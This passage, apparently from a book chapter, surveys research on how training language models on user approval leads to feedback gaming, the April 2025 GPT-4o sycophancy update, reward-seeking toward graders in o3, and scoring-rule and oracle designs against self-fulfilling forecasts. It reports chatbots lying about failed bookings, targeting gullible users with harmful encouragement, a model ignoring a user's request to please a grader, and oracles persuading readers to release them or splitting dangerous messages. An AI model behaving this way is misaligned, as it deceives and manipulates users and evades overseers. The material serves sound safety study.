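Even a person's considered preference may not show in her behaviour. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user who wants calm music while she works but struggles to stop listening to a favourite singer. She chooses whether to start listening, but how long she continues depends on impulse. If the singer holds her attention three times as long as calm music does, a service that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless she turns down more than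 two-thirds of the offers. Each time she refuses, she misses music she would have enjoyed. Shirali proves that only users who plan far enough ahead find it worthwhile to refuse this often, and that the service steers everyone else towards its own objective. Giving users a way to register disapproval that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to plan.

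## What happened when models were trained on human approval

The service in Shirali's model offers whatever keeps the user listening, even when she would prefer something calmer. A chatbot trained on users' ratings is in much the same position, because training strengthens whatever users rate highly. Developers still have reasons to train this way, since ratings cost nothing to collect, satisfied users tend to come back, and the model can learn what different users like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects by training chatbots on ratings from simulated users.

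Williams and colleagues call the result *feedback gaming*, which means getting positive feedback through harmful influence on the person who gives it, such as deception or manipulation. A user may give a thumbs-up because the model flattered an opinion she already held, lied to her, or changed what she wants. The weaknesses they say a model could exploit include people's malleable preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the fact that people see only part of what a system does. Changing preferences is therefore only one way to game feedback.

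### Four kinds of conversation

The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, picked out those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the chatbot to make the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. The chatbot's replies vary at random, and training reinforces the variants that users like, without any step that plans a strategy.

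The chatbot learned a harmful way to get good ratings in each of the four situations the conversations covered. The last column distinguishes the kinds of influence involved.

| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do | How this raised the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks to a "therapist" about something harmful she badly wants to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage her, sometimes with practical tips | It exploited her liking for validation, since she already had the desire |
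| A user asks a political question that reveals her opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | It exploited the same liking |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that she cannot see | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk her out of the trip | It changed what she believed or planned, and so how she rated the chatbot |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks | It changed what she decided to do, which improved her later ratings |

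These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though they often contradicted the chatbot's earlier safety training. Williams and colleagues found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The undecided user's case comes closest to a change in preferences, but it is weak evidence that approval training changes what people want. The researchers decided in advance that users who took the harmful action would enjoy it, a set-up they call unrealistic. All the main conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, too short to show whether a new preference would persist.

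### Two users in a hundred

Many real people would rate a therapist more highly for telling them a difficult truth than for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving the rest appropriate advice. In the main version, these descriptions suggested that the user was gullible or too dependent on the therapist, but the result also held without such hints.

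The chatbot gets the best ratings by telling the groups apart and encouraging only the 2 per cent, because it would lose their approval if it encouraged nobody and the approval of the other 98 per cent if it encouraged everyone.

This makes the experiment more relevant to real products, because the simulated users need to resemble only a small minority of real ones. It also makes the behaviour hard to spot. Suppose the employment office trained its adviser on applicants' ratings, and the adviser learned to talk the most suggestible 2 per cent into course A. A manager who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would, on average, find one such case and might take it for an ordinary mistake.

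Paid raters are harder to target in this way, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. It can still exploit weaknesses that raters share. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

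Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. They first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75 per cent of the data.

The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, regardless of how users had rated them. They tried four versions of this filter, and none was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. Instead, the chatbot learned to raise doubts about the trip, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users might never find out why the chatbot had raised these doubts, whereas they would eventually discover that they had no ticket.

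In the therapy and political conversations, the judge was good at recognising harmful replies and removed many of them. The chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline replies that remained.

Models trained on exploitable feedback often scored the same as before on public tests for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the truth, so the tests missed the change in behaviour. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained therapy chatbot was indistinguishable from the original on these tests. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour. A developer could look for the harm in conversations like those used in training, but an outside tester without access to them would struggle to do the same.

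The researchers also let one of the therapy chatbots write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and often argued for manipulating or deceiving her for her own good. Training had not rewarded any written reasoning. This looks like intent as Ward and colleagues define it, but written reasoning does not always reflect what produced an answer, so Williams and colleagues do not treat it as proof. Their results show that training selected for influence on users, but not whether the chatbot pursued that influence on purpose.

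### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

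OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

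The checks before release did not stop it. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users, which suggested that people liked it. The company gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

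Approval therefore influenced both the model's training, through ratings, and then OpenAI's decision to release it, through favourable reactions from users. The release decision is a case of outer selection. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and will hold back a model over concerns about its behaviour even when user trials look good.

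The episode shows that feedback from real users can reward sycophancy, because people often give a thumbs-up to agreement, and that the model exploited this weakness. It does not show how much of the change the thumbs-up signal caused, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI also did not report measuring what users believed or wanted after using the model. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

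In the month-long study of daily conversations with an AI, more people came to prefer AI for personal conversations. This is the best recent sign of a change in what people want, but the study compared conversation topics, so it does not show that training on approval caused the shift.

### How an unrewarded habit spreads

A model can become sycophantic even when nobody rewards agreement. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection shifts a population's average for some trait, such as tail length. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and let ω (omega) be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For any trait that can be judged from the text alone, the average level T changes by

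ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The right-hand side is the covariance of the two quantities, which is positive when answers that show the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose a model flatters in 20 per cent of its answers, and a training step makes each flattering answer 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share of flattering answers rises to 24 per cent. The calculation is the same whether training rewarded flattery itself or something that happens to be more common in flattering answers, such as useful detail. Soubki and colleagues call flattery a *hitchhiker* in the second case.

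They tested this by training a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right during training, from 10 to 90 per cent. Afterwards, they gave the model questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether its answer changed when the suggestion did. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion.

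The model could easily have learned this habit because following a suggestion that is right half the time is more accurate than guessing among four options. The experiment involved no human raters, so the model did not influence anyone's feedback, beliefs or wants. But it shows that removing approval from the reward may not remove sycophancy if people's suggestions in the training data are often right.

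The equation shows which traits became more likely, but not why the training favoured them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the separate training pressures on a trait. The aim is to find which pressures make an unwanted trait more common, so that developers can change the training instead of correcting the model afterwards.

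### Models that learn what the grader likes

Paying attention to whatever assigns the reward could spread in this way. Flattery helps only in tasks where people respond to it, but working out what the grader rewards can help in every task. If developers spread the same amount of training over ten kinds of task, a trick that works in only one of them gets a tenth of the practice, while attention to the grader can earn reward in all ten. Højmark and colleagues expect models to become more likely to find and use this strategy as reinforcement learning continues, because it scores well in so many settings. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which sufficiently diverse training lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate even when it is very rare at the start.

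The strongest evidence that this happens in a large model comes from experiments on o3 by Højmark and colleagues. A late version of o3 broke its promise far more often after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task. The researchers also tested coding style, which has nothing to do with honesty. For example, one set of invented documents described users who preferred one way of writing a loop and a grader that preferred another. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader.

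For comparison, some documents described a disagreement between two parties that were not graders. With these documents, the models' tendency to take one side changed comparatively little over the training run. Later versions had therefore become more responsive to what they had learned about graders in particular, not simply better at absorbing whatever the documents said.

Training a model to cheat strengthened the effect. Changing the documents shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on tests to get more reward. Some models also mention graders openly. In one transcript, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but the surrounding data revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the request.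 Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking, so it does not indicate how often this happens.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One attempt on a different model does not overturn the o3 results, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

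Like the promise test, none of these tests gave a model the chance to change what the grader liked.

### What this means for an objective-uncertain agent

In most of these experiments, and in the GPT-4o update, the reward came from people's reactions or from a grader. An objective-uncertain agent should instead be scored by the person's true objective, so it would gain nothing by telling a user that a failed booking had succeeded. The defence of assistance games assumes this kind of scoring. The lying chatbot shows what can happen when feedback becomes the score instead, so it is not a counterexample to that defence.

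In practice, however, developers can only estimate a person's true objective. Training an agent to score well on that estimate can reward it for exploiting the estimate's errors, as with the adviser that pressured applicants. Suppose the developers' model of users treats a thumbs-up as a sign that the advice was good, and this is right for 98 per cent of users. The model would look accurate on average, but training would reward the agent for giving the other 2 per cent the same harmful encouragement that the therapy chatbot learned to give.

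The therapy chatbot, which was trained directly on approval, could recognise users who approved of harmful advice, and it used that knowledge to get their approval. An objective-uncertain agent that treated approval as evidence could use the same knowledge to give those users' ratings less weight. It would do so only if its model of users linked the signs that identify them to unreliable ratings. The developers would have to supply that link or find evidence for it besides the ratings themselves.

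Building the agent by reinforcement learning creates a separate problem, even if developers choose a good score. The Højmark results suggest that a trained network can come to act on its beliefs about whatever assigns the score. Such an agent would behave well as long as the grader judged correctly, so its good behaviour in training would not show whether it was serving the person or the grader.

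None of these experiments tested the incentive that arises when preferences can change. The listener's music service gained by shifting her taste only if it planned at least five steps ahead, but the successful training runs by Williams and colleagues covered one or two steps. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with the shorter conversations. They attribute this to their weak training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer conversations improve.

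## How a reward for accuracy can lead a predictor to steer people

A chatbot trained on approval can earn a good rating with a flattering lie. Rewarding a system for accuracy instead may not remove the incentive to influence people, because some forecasts help to make themselves true. If a bank judges that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, the extra cost makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Its examples include traffic forecasts, stock-price forecasts and recommendations.

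A predictor rewarded for the accuracy of performative forecasts can do better by learning more about people or by making them easier to predict.

### Rules that reward honest forecasts

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability q for an event whose real probability is p. A common way to score the forecast is by squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. The expected error is

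p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² measures how far the forecast q is from the true probability p. The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when the event is certain or impossible. A forecaster that cannot affect p cannot change this second term, so its best choice is to announce q = p.

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster that cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Squared error and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and large language models learn to predict text by maximising it.

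If the forecast can change p, the guarantee fails, because the forecaster can also reduce its error by making the event more predictable.

### A forecast of who will choose A

Suppose the employment office publishes a forecast, q, of the probability that an applicant will choose course A. With no forecast, 30 per cent of applicants choose it. Publishing the forecast raises the share to 0.3 + 0.5q, perhaps because applicants take the forecast as a sign of what people like them prefer.

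A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Here it must satisfy q = 0.3 + 0.5q, and the only solution is 0.6. Publishing this forecast doubles the share of applicants choosing A, from 30 to 60 per cent. The office could keep the share at 30 per cent by publishing nothing, but not by publishing an accurate forecast.

Substituting 0.3 + 0.5q for p in the formula for expected error gives 0.3 − 0.1q. The error falls as the forecast q rises, so a predictor scored on what happens after its forecast is released does best by announcing 1.0.

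| Forecast | Share choosing A | Error from being wrong | Error from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The forecast that earns the highest reward is false, since one applicant in five still chooses B. But it makes applicants more predictable, which raises the reward by more than the error lowers it.

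Raising the forecast from 0.6 to 0.62 moves the true probability to 0.61, so the forecast is now off by 0.01. This adds only 0.0001 to the expected error. But the change also makes applicants slightly more predictable, which reduces the error by 0.0021, so the predictor scores better by 0.002 overall.

The predictor has no preference for A itself. If the share choosing A were 0.1 + 0.5q, the only honest forecast would be 0.2, but the error would be 0.1 + 0.3q, so announcing 0 would minimize it. The size of the exaggeration depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty when something happens that the forecaster called impossible, which rules out announcing 1.0 in the original example. The best forecast under that rule is about 0.82, which makes the share choosing A about 0.71.

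A predictor can also steer people with forecasts that come true. Suppose applicants ignore any forecast below 0.5, which leaves the share choosing A at 0.3, but follow the crowd when the forecast is 0.5 or higher, which raises the share to 0.9. Now 0.3 and 0.9 are both fixed points. Their expected errors are 0.21 and 0.09, so the predictor minimizes its expected error by forecasting 0.9, which triples the share choosing A. A manager who compared the forecasts with the results would find that they matched.

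*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The formula for their reaction has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, where the forecast equals the resulting probability of a run. If the AI is scored by squared error, it gets its best expected score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the real probability 94.6 per cent. A forecast of 10 per cent would have been exactly right, and the bank would probably have survived.

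### How far the best forecast can be from the truth

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for a predictive model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error after people react to it, and *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the outcomes that it brings about. In the employment office, announcing 1.0 is optimal and announcing 0.6 is stable. They also prove that the two kinds of model are close together if the loss function is suitably curved and people's behaviour changes only a little when the model does.

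Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a better scoring rule could make the optimal forecast honest. They prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. This can happen even when people's reactions dampen the forecast's influence, as in the employment office, where raising the forecast by 10 points raises the share by only 5. Such cases are not rare, because if people's reactions are drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

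There is also a limit to the damage. For squared error with two outcomes, the gap between the forecast that scores best and the truth is at most the strength of people's reaction times the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the employment office example, the limit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.2. A predictor with little influence therefore has little to gain from very inaccurate forecasts.

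When there are only two possible outcomes, designers who know how strongly people can react to a prediction can make the gap as small as they like by choosing a special scoring rule. But the rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They prove that every rule that guarantees a small enough gap has this defect. An AI trained under such a rule might forecast badly where accuracy earns little reward. If there are several fixed points, the rule still rewards the predictor for choosing a particular one.

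With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. Whatever proper scoring rule the designers choose, some reactions will lead to an error at least roughly proportional to how strongly people react. This result is more important because most real questions have more than two possible answers.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts over five outcomes. They found the best forecast under squared error for the 948 that finished computing in time. The average distance between the forecast and the truth was 0.10, which is about the distance produced by overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. The simulations used no data on how strongly real people react to forecasts.

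Fining a predictor for inaccurate forecasts reduces its incentive to steer people but doesn't eliminate it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a forecaster who faces audits, with a larger expected fine the further its forecast is from the right one. In one of the paper's models, called *drift*, the real probability moves towards the forecast. The employment office fits this model because 0.3 + 0.5q is the average of the forecast and 0.6. If the expected fine were half the squared distance between the forecast and 0.6, the best forecast would fall from 1.0 to 0.7. A fine ten times as large would lower it to 0.61, but no finite fine would bring it to exactly 0.6.

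Chan finds that honesty is optimal when the forecaster receives a fixed fee and the incentive comes entirely from the fine. He acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm. He also acknowledges that the set-up assumes some knowledge of the right answer, and this is a problem because an office that already knew the answer was 0.6 would not need the predictor.

The direction of the lie also depends on how people react. In Chan's other model, a confident forecast makes the result less certain, as when supporters who expect to win don't bother to vote. The forecaster then scores better by understating the favourite's chances. Designers who don't know how people will react can't simply correct for exaggeration.

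### Making predictors compete

Another approach is to have the system predict how each option would turn out if an applicant chose it, rather than whether she will choose A. Her choice then can't make the forecast wrong. But the system may still have an incentive to influence that choice, because it will be scored only on the option she chooses.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, whose numbers also fit the employment office. Suppose an applicant has a 50 per cent chance of getting a job after course B but only a 25 per cent chance after course A, and she takes whichever course has the better forecast. If the predictor is honest, she takes B, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it falsely claims that B offers only a 20 per cent chance, she takes A, so nobody discovers the lie about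 B. The predictor's expected score rises to −0.56 because the result of A is easier to predict.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can prevent such steering when there is one predictor and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. Designers like symmetric rules because they can use them without specifying which outcomes are good.

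Hudson avoids the result by having at least two predictors compete in a zero-sum contest. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Suppose a second predictor honestly gives B a 50 per cent chance, and the applicant goes by the most favourable forecast for each course, so she takes B. The lying predictor's logarithmic score is −0.92 and the honest predictor's is −0.69, so the lying predictor ends up with −0.22 (subtracted before rounding). Even if the lie had worked, both predictors would have given the same forecast for A, and both would have scored zero. Making the outcome more predictable helps every predictor equally, so none gains an advantage.

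Hudson proves that when the predictors compete in this way, and none could do better by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker takes the option she would prefer if she knew the truth, and every predictor gives an honest forecast for that option. The predictors have no incentive to misreport the other options, but only a weak incentive to be precise about them. If the decision-maker is willing to choose at random among the options she finds acceptable, she can get honest forecasts for all of them.

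He also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentive by accident. In particular, training several predictors and rewarding each for its own accuracy would not remove the incentive to steer people.

The main theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Some of Hudson's methods tolerate small errors, but one does not. It rewards honesty about every option by always choosing an option the predictors disagree on, so if they make slight mistakes, the choice has nothing to do with what the decision-maker wants.

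The options also have to be specific enough. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. The forecast can still influence what she orders, for instance by leading her to expect a poor meal and choose something cheap. The method can be quick even if she lists every dish, because she can repeatedly compare one half of the remaining options with the other. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options. But asking about each option separately does not remove a forecast's influence on things other than which option the person chooses. If telling an applicant that she will love course A makes her enjoy it more, the forecast is still performative after she has enrolled.

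Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately accounted for how each prediction changed a simulated user's decision, which gave the models a strong incentive to steer. Without competition, a model became more accurate about the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's payoff stopped improving. When models competed for zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy increased and the user's payoff kept rising.

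In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. Making two different predictions from that model compete reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for steering. Hudson suspects this was because the simulated user tried a wider range of actions during training. The results are encouraging but too limited to justify relying on the method yet, since the user chose among a handful of actions and the outcomes came from a randomly generated network.

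### Whether ordinary training rewards steering

These results all concern the forecast with the best score, but training may not lead a predictor to find it. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive can be present but hidden from the learner.

Language models first learn by *self-supervised learning*, in which an algorithm hides part of a text and trains the model to fill it in. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls this "postdiction" rather than prediction in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. When GPT-3, an early large language model, guessed the next word of a training document, someone had usually written that word years before. The guess could not change the word, so training gave the model no incentive to try.

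Byrnes had earlier been more worried. *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* describes a scenario in which developers ask a model to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on journal articles about whatever it names. Suppose the articles on pyrite are confusing and those on hematite are clear. A model often has to think ahead to predict the next word. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word after it. If the model judges each answer by how plausible the whole continuation seems, it may name hematite because the articles that follow will be easier to predict.

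A commenter objected that this would be a mistake in reasoning. If the model knows that the answer "pyrite" will bring articles about pyrite, the fact that those articles are strange is not evidence against that answer. The commenter added that training would not reward the mistake, because training adjusts the model towards the word that actually appeared. It therefore discourages an answer that is less likely to be correct at that point, even if the answer would have made later text easier to predict.

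Byrnes agreed that the reasoning would be illogical and that training does not reward manipulation as such. He worried that a model built from useful but imperfect habits of thought might still make the error. When it learns that a likely event X causes an unlikely event Y, it should raise its estimate of Y's probability, but it might lower its estimate of X's probability instead. Two years later, he saw this as one of many ordinary reasoning errors and expected a model to correct it as it learned.

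The commenter's objection is the stronger argument when applied to current language models, but it relies on a particular kind of training. At the employment office, an ordinary training update takes an applicant's choice as given and moves the forecast towards it. The forecasts settle around 0.6, where the average update is zero. If the office instead trains by trial and error, it tries forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 on different groups, finds average errors of 0.24 and 0.23, keeps the better forecast and repeats the process. It will end up announcing 1.0. The applicants and the measure of accuracy are the same in both cases, but only trial and error takes into account that a forecast can reduce the error by changing what applicants choose.

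Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about several training methods that hold people's reaction constant while improving the forecast. Under suitable conditions, these methods bring the predictor to a fixed point or close to one. Which fixed point it reaches depends on incidental factors, such as where it started, rather than on how predictable people are at that point.

Much of the informal debate about such predictors began with Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a powerful prediction machine that might make self-fulfilling prophecies. John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) offered a prize for a clear account of how a machine that gives itself no special place in its model of the world could go wrong. In the discussion that followed, Maxwell and one of his critics found that they had assumed different training methods.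 The critic assumed that the machine predicts the future and earns rewards when its predictions come true, while Maxwell assumed that it learns from a fixed set of questions and answers.

A predictor can also drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts even if nothing rewards it for its influence. In an example from Byrnes's *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, investors secretly watch a model's forecasts of share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its forecasts of rises therefore come true more often than its forecasts of falls, and it gradually stops predicting falls. Byrnes suggests telling the model what the investors saw and did, so that it can learn the real cause of the price rises.

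Hudson lists several ways a predictor might still come to choose forecasts for their effects. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to. Competition between companies or between versions of a model might favour predictors that steer people. Developers might also replace today's gradual updates with another training method.

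### What myopia prevents

According to Demski, ordinary training gives so little reward for steering because it is *myopic*, meaning that it rewards each answer only for its success on the current question. In *Partial Agency*, he considers a network that could make a later question easier by giving a particular answer to an earlier one. Training would not especially favour that answer, because the improvement appears in the score for the later question.

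Researchers also use the term for systems that themselves pursue only present rewards. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which Evan Hubinger co-wrote, calls an agent *time-limited myopic* if it gives no weight to future rewards. If its task is to imitate a person, for example, it will never imitate her badly now to make her easier to imitate later.

Suppose the employment office's predictor could give an applicant an absurd forecast today, with an expected error of 0.30 instead of 0.24, and thereby make her so dependent on its advice that its error on every later question about her fell to 0.10. A predictor that minimizes its total error would give the absurd forecast if it expected at least one more question about her. A myopic predictor would give the more accurate forecast, because it minimizes only its error on the current question.

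But the same myopic predictor could still forecast that she is certain to choose A. That forecast changes her answer to the current question and lowers the error from 0.24 to 0.20, even if future errors don't count. Myopia prevents this kind of steering only if the score also excludes a forecast's effect on the outcome it predicts.

Myopic training also does not guarantee a myopic model. Hudson warns that a model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it knows that its forecasts can affect what happens. In the historical data, the most accurate forecast is also the one that will *turn out* most accurate, so researchers cannot tell from good performance there which of the two the model has learned to choose.

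## Asking what would happen if the answer were not read

One way to remove a predictor's incentive to steer people is to score it only on outcomes its forecast could not have changed. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes doing this by hiding some of the answers.

In this literature, an *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one message it could send would persuade its readers to release it, and that being released would earn it the highest possible reward. If people read its answers before scoring them, its best policy is to send that message.

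### Scoring only the hidden answers

Their *counterfactual oracle* works in five steps:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that a machine can check later, such as whether an applicant chooses A.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random device hides the answer with a small probability h. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this event an *erasure*, E.
4. If the device does not hide the answer, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
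5. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule S.

The expected reward is therefore

h × E[S(F, o) | E].

The oracle's answer is scored only when nobody reads it, so the answer cannot affect F in those cases. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the value of F that it expects when the answer goes unread. It gains nothing by persuading readers to release it, because its reward is already fixed at 0 before they see the answer.

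At the employment office, 30 per cent of applicants choose A when they see no forecast. When a forecast q is hidden from them, its expected squared error is (q − 0.3)² + 0.21. A forecast of 1.0, the best under ordinary scoring, then has an expected error of 0.70, compared with 0.21 for the honest forecast of 0.3.

The design requires that the oracle be unable to tell in advance which answers the device will hide, because training gives it no guidance about answers it knows people will read. Nobody may tamper with the automatic scoring. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to try the treatment even when the answer is hidden. Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after the device hides the first one's answer, because the first oracle could foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

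The oracle also learns slowly, because it learns only from hidden answers. If it needs N scored examples, the office must on average ask

N / h

questions. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants a year and the oracle needs 1,000 examples. Hiding one forecast in 100 yields ten examples a year, so training takes a century. Hiding one in ten cuts this to ten years, but then 100 applicants a year get no forecast.

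The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the method in ordinary machine-learning terms. "Online" means the system keeps learning as new cases arrive. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that online training can produce a different model from training on historical records, because the oracle trains on questions where its answer would usually have influenced the outcome.

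Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on those people read did not. For a company that would otherwise have made a profit of 6, the network learns to predict 6, and the profit rises to 7.8 when people read the prediction. The only prediction that would come true after people read it is 10.5.

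Even correct scoring does not guarantee that the trained model ignores its effect on readers. Rubi and Johannes compare the model to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer to impress their real friends. In their view, a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it is *consequence-blind*, meaning it chooses its answers without considering their effects.

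### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but limits which answers the oracle can give. The designers write a list of permitted answers they believe are harmless, such as "yes" and "no". They can also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers. The reward for answering each question must depend only on that question, or the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless answers.

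Two oracles could do the same together. Suppose an answer of five binary digits is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten digits. The office might ask one oracle for the first five digits and another for the rest. If it can check the answer only once it has all ten, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. The office avoids this if it can check and score the first half before it asks for the second.

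A short list of allowed answers makes it harder for the oracle to talk someone into releasing it, but does not prevent self-fulfilling answers. Suppose the oracle can answer only "A" or "B", and scores a point if an applicant chooses the course it names. Without hearing an answer, 70 per cent of applicants choose B. If hearing "A" leads 90 per cent to choose A, while hearing "B" changes nothing, the oracle scores more by answering "A". Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, where the best answer is the same whether or not people hear it.

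### Asking about each possible answer

The early plans for Scientist AI had users ask how likely an event would be if the system's output had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it at once. This assumption in the question replaced hiding answers during training. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly describes a design where erasures happen only in the world the system uses for planning. Users don't have to lose any real answers, but the system has to predict a situation it may never have observed.

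Fornasiere and colleagues ask a different question: what would the probability of an event be if the system gave the answer q? They put this question for many values of q. Bengio and colleagues write the Predictor's reply as

Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)),

where Q̃ is the answer that the scaffold releases. The symbol "do" means that someone sets the released answer to q from outside.

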